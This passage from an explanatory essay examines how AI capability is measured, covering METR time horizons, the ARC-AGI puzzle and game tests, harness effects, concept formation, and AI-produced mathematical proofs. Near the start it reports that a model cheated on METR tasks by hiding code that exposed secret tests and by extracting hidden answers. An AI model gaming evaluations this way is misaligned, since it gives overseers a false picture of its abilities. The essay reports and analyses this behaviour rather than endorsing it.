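The 240-fold growth also depends on the top of the scale, which METR trusts least. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number taking eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. With so few tasks near the top, nobody can estimate the shape of Mythos Preview's curve with any confidence, and *k* may appear unchanged only because the data couldn't reveal a change.

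Cheating makes newer models even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Its horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these runs, and METR endorsed neither figure. People may also be tempted to cheat when they can't solve a problem, but METR recorded its contractors' screens to prevent this. Reinforcement learning can particularly encourage cheating in models because it rewards whatever passes the check. Some failures that look like gaps in ability may therefore come from what training rewarded.

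METR has since relied less on a single number. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model efficiently and a test of judging conceptual arguments. On November 20 it published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

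The continuity view can explain these results, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply where no program can check the answer. Its supporters would expect models to improve once developers find a way to reward good judgment. The missing-mechanism view can explain them too, because designing a useful test requires noticing what nobody has yet measured. The scores don't favor either view, but the rejected designs might. If they had beginners' faults, such as being too easy or too vague, the models may only need more practice. If they were technically competent but measured nothing anyone would want to know, that would be less like the way people fail, since people who can build a good test usually know what it is for.

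## Can language models work out rules they have never met?

Models improve fastest at work that developers can give them practice in, so a high score may reflect practice more than intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, argued that researchers should distinguish skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. If two people reach the same chess rating, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is the better learner. Developers can raise a program's skill at one task to almost any level by building in knowledge or adding training data, so we can't infer much from that skill about how the program would do at the next task.

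Leaving out some weights, Chollet's measure is the average of this fraction over a range of tasks:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what a system has before it begins learning a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty compares two programs, the shortest one that solves the test and the shortest one that solves the training examples. It is the fraction of the first program that the second doesn't already contain. If the test only repeats the training examples, that fraction is zero and a perfect score shows no generalization. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore made a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. It gives everyone the same few examples and requires only basic knowledge, such as what an object is.

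### From grids to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, then gives the solver a new first grid and asks for the second. In one sort of puzzle, the second grid keeps only the largest shape from the first. Other puzzles involve completing a pattern or letting objects fall. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but has rules that take several steps to work out.

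ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game BP35, the left key moves the character one cell left unless a solid block is in the way. If gravity points up and the cell above is empty, the character rises. Clicking a green support removes it. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they discovered such rules. One player thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Super Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object didn't behave like one.

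| Test | Released | What the solver does | How people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers a rule from pairs of grids | About 30 seconds per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with more complicated rules | About 300 seconds per puzzle; average score 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learns and completes a game without instructions | At least two of ten new players completed each game |

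The times come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newest test, and the 60 percent figure comes from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least one person can solve each game, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the foundation tested 486 members of the public, without selecting for skill, and gave them at most 30 minutes per game.

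The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on efficiency as well as success. If the median person who finished a level took *h* actions and a model took *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total, so a model that played the first level of every such game as efficiently as people and then got stuck would score 6.7 percent.

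### What critics expected and what happened

All the ARC-AGI-3 scores in this table come from the foundation's Standard harness, the same basic software for every model.

| Test | Model | Date | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0 |
| | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5 |
| | o3 | December 2024 | 75.7 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5 |
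| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 |

For four years the first test seemed to support the missing-mechanism view. Developers scaled up pretraining enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but the score rose by only five points. Then OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length. Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison 2024, a programmer's blog). With 172 times as much computation, o3 reached 87.5 percent, though it had also trained on the test's public examples.

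Some critics kept citing the tests as evidence of a permanent limit. In March, more than a year after o3's result, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that its analysis predicts the persistent difficulty large networks have with ARC puzzles. The foundation's report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), said in January that the coming third test "requires new AI capabilities to succeed", including exploration, planning and memory.

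The best score on that test rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in under six months. In July, Alberto had noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put models at the top of the scale by the end of the year. He called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent both scandalously bad and scandalously good, since it was twenty times the previous version's score three months earlier. Extending the line would have predicted later scores better than treating the low score as a sign of a lasting barrier.

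### Two scores for the same model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. For ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model each new picture of the game, passes the model's move back, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. A capable model can fail because a poor harness leaves out information it needs.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the foundation's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarize older material instead of dropping it, a method they call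 compaction. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced one-sixth as much text.

They also estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent, while Alberto had put the human score above 90 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but some gap is likely when the baseline includes only people who finished a level.

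In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. He rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize then began publishing a second score, from a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses the developer's own memory management. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for Astra and the cost of each run on the private games. The reasoning setting controls how much the model thinks before it moves.

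| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The runs with better scores also cost less, because a model that remembers what it has worked out doesn't need to work it out again. The private set used for these runs has 55 games, so the 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found much larger differences, with costs varying more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests.

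TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a stronger criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. This criticism doesn't fit the foundation's description of the adapter, which preserves the model's own reasoning and summaries and adds no hints about the games.

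The Standard harness score is fairer for comparing different companies' models, because every model is tested under the same conditions. For comparing a model with people, the adapter score is fairer. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter is closer to how the human testers played, although it gives the model memory only within a game.

EconoTimes (2026) still reported both figures for Astra in late October. By then, according to Liu and colleagues, models with well-designed harnesses had also reached the top of the scale on the public games. Those scores are weaker evidence than Astra's because the public games are easier and anyone building a harness can study them first.

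### Was the ability there all along?

On the continuity view, models could always infer unfamiliar rules to some extent and have become more reliable at it. The low scores in March may also have understated what they could do. In an experiment described in *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rebuilt five of the public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the official test, completed every level of all five. The text versions weren't exact copies, since some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in seeing the board. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) makes the same argument, based on a system that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels. On a typical cleared level, it used 77 percent as many actions as people did.

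The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had drawn the opposite conclusion in the spring. With a harness that researchers at Duke University had built by hand, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, so it could evidently read that game's pictures. With the same harness, it still scored 0 on another game, BP35. But reading one game's pictures doesn't show that a model can read another's, and a handmade strategy may contain clues about what to look for.

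Liu and colleagues compared how people and models learned the games. Players drew an analogy with something outside the game, like the Mario pipe, in 26 percent of the successful human games and 22 percent of the successful model games. One model recognized a game as a form of peg solitaire. People corrected 11 of 15 mistaken conclusions about the rules, and models corrected 451 of 593, about three-quarters in both cases. They differed most clearly in how they described rules. Half of the human records contained a rough account that left the details open, such as that an enemy follows the player, compared with 14 percent of the models' records. People also explored without a particular hypothesis more often than models did.

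These similarities are to be expected if the continuity view is right, but the comparison has limits. It covers only successful games for people and mainly successful ones for models, so it reveals little about how either gets stuck. Some harnesses also had models write exact rules as code, which could explain why rough descriptions were scarce. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the classification, though the researchers checked samples and found few errors.

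### Did reinforcement learning and search supply it?

A second explanation is that something was missing and a new training method supplied it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that the latest base models, which haven't been trained to reason, still do badly on ARC-AGI-1. If so, Chollet was right that more pretraining wouldn't be enough. On this explanation, developers took a few years to find the missing part, and it worked with the networks they already had.

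The later gains are harder to classify because, once training by trial and error was standard, doing more of it counted as scale, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the rise from Sol to Astra came from more training and how much from new ideas. Part of Astra's success seems to come from how it uses what it finds. In its notes, it reduced each game to a sort of algebra, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. When the foundation tried a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own search programs, whereas people had to write AlphaGo Zero's search procedure. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the game.

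The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to complete the games. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly all or nothing, and says that a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as people do. This counts against the view that models get through such games by blind trial and error, but it doesn't show how they came to understand them.

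### Did developers train for the puzzles?

The third explanation is practice. Developers can have a model invent and solve puzzles like those in a test, then train on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms. After millions of such puzzles, a model is familiar with a test that was meant to be new to it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that this has probably happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. Models receive the grids as numbers, and ARC has its own code for matching numbers to colors. Gemini 3 used the correct colors in its written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

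Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model trained only on ARC data, with 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. After about four hours on one processor, it had solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, close to o3's first score on private ones. It solved only about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. So a system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without being able to do much else, including solving harder puzzles in the same format.

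The evidence is more mixed for ARC-AGI-3, whose private games were designed to differ from the public ones. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 on Witness, a set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning keeps private, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, yet scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, one of the creators of ARC-AGI-3, answered that one low score could be an isolated failure, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

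These explanations are compatible, and practice probably helped produce every score in the table after GPT-4o's. Practice can also produce a general ability, as when someone who has played many kinds of games picks up a new one quickly.

Two experiments could show how much pretraining and practice each contributed. Developers could test whether pretraining is enough by giving base models of increasing size, with no training to reason, puzzles that were kept out of their training data. If scores rose steadily with size, that would suggest reinforcement learning is a shortcut rather than a necessity. Developers could measure the effect of practice by training two copies of a model, one with puzzle games and one without, and comparing them on new games. Only the companies that build the largest models can run these experiments on them.

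Outsiders could run a simpler test by giving a finished model a kind of puzzle that nobody had published when its training ended. If Astra did well at once, practice on the format couldn't be the main reason. If it started near zero and its successors caught up within months, as happened with ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, that would suggest models need training for each new kind of puzzle. The low first scores on those two benchmarks are weak evidence for this, though, because designers looking for puzzles that are hard for AI will keep the ones that current models fail. A fair test would need puzzles chosen without first trying them on a model.

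Liu and colleagues also recommend testing models on games whose rules contradict familiar expectations. People would do worse at these games too, so it would be useful to measure how much more the models' scores drop than people's.

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Each time models have mastered one ARC test, the foundation has introduced a harder one. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", which critics can cite if they think the tests are a way of never conceding defeat. But the test's designers said in advance how they would interpret a pass. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, says that a top score wouldn't mean that general intelligence had arrived, while an unsolved test would show that it hadn't. The foundation has interpreted Astra's high score accordingly.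 It calls the result meaningful progress but says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

The second half is less certain than it sounds. A model can fail because its harness discards its reasoning or because it misreads the board, and both problems seem to have lowered the early scores. Testers have to rule out such causes before they can conclude from a failed test that a model lacks an ability.

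A system can also pass a test without the ability the test was built to detect, as Deep Blue did with chess. Critics accused of moving the goalposts can legitimately make this point, but anyone can make it after any success, so it needs evidence. There is such evidence for ARC-AGI-1, where Cognizant's tiny specialized network came close to o3's score. There is much less for ARC-AGI-3, and critics who say Astra passed without really working out the rules should be able to show how it did so.

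Chollet has partly changed his mind. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said that progress has been twice as fast as he predicted and that he now expects general intelligence sooner.

Chollet's definition of intelligence is harder to satisfy than his tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 also counts only the actions a player takes within the game, whereas Chollet's 2019 formula divides by the prior knowledge and experience the player brings to it. A model that has practiced on a million similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen any, if both take the same number of actions. The human testers had prior experience too (one recognized a Mario pipe), but nobody knows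 how much of Astra's training resembled the test. OpenAI would have to disclose that before anyone could say how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition.

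## Can language models form new concepts and learn from little experience?

The designers of an ARC game already know the rules that a player has to work out. Scientists sometimes need an idea nobody has had before, and children need thousands that are new only to them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks forming such ideas is the main thing language models can't do. There is now much more evidence to compare with his claim, because in 2026 AI systems produced hundreds of manuscripts on open mathematical problems, and several groups trained models without any modern text.

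### Originated and copied ideas

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas people arrive at themselves, which he calls originary, from ideas they take from someone else. An originary idea needn't be novel. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who learned much of his mathematics in India from an old book of theorems, rediscovered many known results. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. Ramanujan still originated those ideas, and they are as good evidence of his ability as his new ones.

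Hardy could tell when Ramanujan had rediscovered a known result because he knew how few books Ramanujan had read. A language model is trained on much of published mathematics, so any solution it gives may come from memory. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed.

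Testers can get around this by requiring ideas that are new to everyone, although few people ever have one, or by keeping an idea out of the training text and seeing whether the model reinvents it.

Even a new and useful definition may not show much understanding. When a commenter asked about a model that solves a problem by introducing one, Benson-Tilsen answered that a short script could print a long list of definitions by pairing up known mathematical properties, and that some of them would probably be new and useful. He is looking for the understanding that normally comes with a concept, which lets someone recognize new instances, reshape the idea when they learn more about it, and see what new evidence means for it. He would have been impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature.

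### Three tests

Around the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt pressed Benson-Tilsen to name things that AI would not do soon. Benson-Tilsen named three: coming up on its own with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians, doing insightful science on its own, and performing as well as the language models of the time after training on 1/300 as much data.

People could argue for years about whether a concept is interesting or a piece of science is insightful. Ben Pace, another commenter, suggested a more definite version in 2023. As he understood the argument, language models would not, in the next three years, produce any new concept that more than 10 percent of the people in some field used or that appeared in a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but expected some marginal cases. He said he would change his mind if a model produced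 concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as often, in a field that needed them. He has since said that models may plausibly show a partial form of concept formation, though large numbers of good concepts would still surprise him.

Other kinds of AI had already met something like Pace's standard. After DeepMind's Go programs began invading corners early in the game, professional players took up the move. Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind later extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on other positions of the same kind. So a neural network can form new concepts that experts find useful. But AlphaZero could play millions of games and see the result of each, and the researchers had to extract the concepts themselves.

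### A model that has never read about angular momentum

Benson-Tilsen proposed a thought experiment about whether a language model could reinvent a concept. Developers would remove everything related to angular momentum from the training text but keep discussions of ordinary momentum and rotation. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about angular momentum.

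Suppose a 1-kilogram ball circles on a frictionless table at 2 meters per second, held by a string that passes through a hole 1 meter away. Someone pulls the string from below until the ball is half a meter from the hole, and the ball speeds up to 4 meters per second. Its momentum, mass times speed, doubles and its energy of motion quadruples, but its angular momentum, mass times speed times distance from the hole, stays at 2. The description doesn't mention that product, so a learner without the concept has to think of multiplying by the distance. Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with "red and smaller than a microwave", which a model could probably infer from two lists of objects, but which only joins two ideas it already has.

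Nick Tarleton expected a near-future reasoning model to pass. He thought that, given several problems involving angular momentum, it would identify the quantity they had in common, **r** × **p**, the cross product of position and momentum. It could then build up the rest of the idea from further sets of problems. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised by this either, and that his own example was confused.

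Benson-Tilsen had trouble deciding what to delete. Physicists worked out much of the theory of angular momentum before anyone had clearly defined the cross product. A model that knew the cross product would have a tool the discoverers lacked, while a model without it might fail for that reason alone. Kepler's laws raise the same difficulty. In 1609 he published the rule that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This rule expresses the conservation of angular momentum, although nobody had that concept yet. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are "smeared out in intellectual history", so an experimenter can't cleanly remove one.

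Tarleton's version also gives the model some help, because whoever collects the problems has already noticed that they belong together. Noticing this may be the hardest part of the discovery. A stricter experiment would scatter the problems among hundreds of unrelated ones.

The commenter Raemon questioned whether new concepts are what matters. In Raemon's view, creativity mostly consists of combining concepts, and very capable people have better building blocks and search among them more efficiently. Raemon thinks models lack only enough persistence and enough ability to notice when they are doing a poor imitation of the work. Angular momentum itself combines mass, speed and distance, so it is hard to distinguish a combination from a new concept. But nearly all of the countless possible combinations are useless. Raemon asked whether Benson-Tilsen thought an efficient search was the missing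 part. If so, their views may be closer than they seem.

### Models that have read only old text

An experimenter who trains a model only on text from before a certain date doesn't have to decide what to delete. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a system with only the knowledge of the early 1900s could come up with relativity, as Einstein did. Several groups have built such models, which the AI researcher Owain Evans named "vintage" models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931.

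Later knowledge can easily leak into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old novel. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this by testing how well the model predicts descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and whether it can recall them when asked. For models of this kind, the prediction error starts to rise around the cutoff date and stays higher afterward, as expected without leaks. If a model with a 1913 cutoff can answer a question about 1969, something has leaked. Leaks about earlier events are harder to detect, because a correct answer about 1815 could come from a book written in 1815 or 2015.

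GPT-1900 is an attempt to test whether a language model can make discoveries. Its developer trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on more physics, and then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain. One of these is the photoelectric effect, in which light below a certain frequency knocks no electrons out of a metal, however bright it is. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for an intermediate version, reports that this version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test and that a later one did better.

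That score is weak evidence of concept formation. Physicists needed years to find out which of many puzzling observations mattered, but the developer gave the model a selection already known to matter. The rewards may also give the model knowledge from after 1900. If the grader knows quantum theory, training will favor answers that resemble it, even if the model's training text never mentions it.

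A vintage model's failure would also be hard to interpret. A model that couldn't get from the photoelectric effect to quantum theory might lack a way of forming concepts, or might just have been trained on too little text to reason well. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as GPT-1900's base model was trained on. A success without leaks or hints would be much more informative than a failure.

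### Hundreds of new proofs

Most evidence from 2026 concerns ideas that are new to everyone, and nearly all of it comes from mathematics. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) suggests why discovery is hard for a model on its own. The paper starts from a rule for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a text contains 1,000 factual statements and 200 of them appear only once, then about 20 percent of further statements from the same source will be new. In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this rule to show that a model whose probabilities match its training text must sometimes state falsehoods.

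The new paper points out that discoveries also have to come from this unseen part, because by definition they aren't in the training text. It places them on a small frontier of plausible conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and shows that even the frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from errors. A system that makes discoveries therefore needs some way to sort its correct guesses from its wrong ones. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can do this in minutes or hours, but a biologist may have to wait months for the results of an experiment.

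OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from attempts at about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results, so very roughly one problem in eleven led to a result the company considered worth publishing. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

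Success rates are lower on problems that someone else has chosen. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compiled 68 open Erdős problems written in Lean, and GPT-6 Astra solved two within the fixed budget. In a separate experiment, an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Mathematicians had solved none of these problems, so a success rate of two or three percent means more than it would on an exam, though some of the problems had probably received little attention.

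The most famous results are in various states of checking.

| Result | Announced | State of checking by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | September 8 | The Lean proof is probably right but doesn't match the written paper |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | October 26 | A committee of five physicists accepted it after checking what the Lean code claims to prove |
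| Riemann Hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude) | November 20 | Several Lean checkers have accepted it, but there is no conventional written proof |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says smooth flows can break down, and that an internal system found the proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the paper and the Lean proof contain different arguments. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

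The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how common prime numbers are. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof in 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean has "full confidence" in the proof. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that another team cut it to about 76,000 lines and also called it correct. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but people still have to check that the code states the right theorem, and no program can determine whether the ideas are new.

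Benson-Tilsen's tests require the systems to work on their own, and it is also unclear how far they did. People chose the problems. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits it with choosing the length of a chain of transformations, and admits that he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics in the proof.

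Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Nobody can say how much of the work the system originated until outsiders know what data and ideas it had access to.

### Does a new proof contain a new concept?

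Around 1830 Évariste Galois studied which equations people can solve with ordinary arithmetic and roots. To answer the question he introduced groups, a way of describing symmetry, which mathematicians and physicists now use far more than his theorem. Someone proving a stated conjecture knows what to aim for and when the work is done, but nobody had told Galois that groups were worth inventing. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits proving conjectures much better than inventing concepts, because a computer can check a proof but can't yet check whether a concept will be fruitful.

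Some of this year's proofs seem to depend on combining existing ideas. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a coauthor of the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The Yang–Mills proof, which gives a theory of particle physics a rigorous mathematical basis, builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as saying that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. On this account, the AI supplied labor and patience that the field had lacked.

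The mass gap, the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, may be a better test. Witten believes there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it soon, the success would be much harder to attribute to patience with existing methods. But such forecasts have been unreliable lately. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

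Tao had also said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Such a connection combines existing ideas, so he evidently doesn't regard combination as a lesser achievement. Nobody yet knows which of these Alpöge's proof contains, if either, because it is so long and rough.

People can adopt a concept only if they can understand it. One mathematician who tried to read OpenAI's paper on a favorite problem said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". But in May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that this has already inspired further work. That is the company's own assessment, and it concerns a result and its methods rather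 than a new concept.

Lean could make the question easier to study, because its code separates definitions from theorems. Mathematicians could list the definitions in the shortened Riemann proof that don't appear in earlier libraries, and count how many other people use them over the next few years. Most will probably be bookkeeping. If even a few became standard, and the records showed that Claude had introduced them, they would be strong evidence that models can meet Benson-Tilsen's first test. So far there is no comparable evidence that models produce such concepts steadily.

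There is less evidence outside mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. This fits the idea that models do better when someone else has defined success, but two cases are too few to generalize from, and both models are older than the ones behind the autumn's proofs.

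A lack of new concepts may also matter less than Benson-Tilsen thinks. People rarely invent powerful concepts, and such concepts spread slowly, so a system that used existing ones very skillfully could do most intellectual work. Researchers might not even need new concepts to build a better system. Benson-Tilsen answers that all children form concepts constantly, and that rare scientific breakthroughs depend on the same ability.

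### How much text a learner needs

Most children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many. Benson-Tilsen's third test is much easier than matching a child, because one three-hundredth of Llama 3's text would still be about 37 billion words, some 370 times what a child hears. He first considered reductions of 1,000 or 10,000 times, but settled on 300 because people had asked him for the least impressive thing that he still didn't expect.

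The comparison with children isn't entirely fair. A model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no child does, and some of its text only supplies that knowledge. Benson-Tilsen allows for this by requiring only as much general knowledge as would fit in the smaller amount of text. Children can also see, touch things and ask questions. But blind children learn to talk and reason well, so sight can't account for most of the difference. Children also start with whatever evolution built in, though the genome is too small to hold much detailed knowledge.

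Poor sample efficiency could matter for two reasons. A system that needs far more data than a person may never get enough in fields where data are scarce. Its need for data may also be a sign that it lacks the learning methods that let people learn quickly and form new concepts. Benson-Tilsen mainly has the second reason in mind. Tarleton replies that enough computing power might let an inefficient learner achieve the same things, but this addresses only the first. Benson-Tilsen doesn't treat sample efficiency as a sure sign either way, though. He says that a model could match GPT-4 after training on a human amount of text without general intelligence being close, and that heavy use of data doesn't prove that general intelligence is far away.

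In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The winners had changed the network's design. Many entrants instead gave the network easy text before hard text, as parents do, but this mostly didn't help. The best entry in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words.

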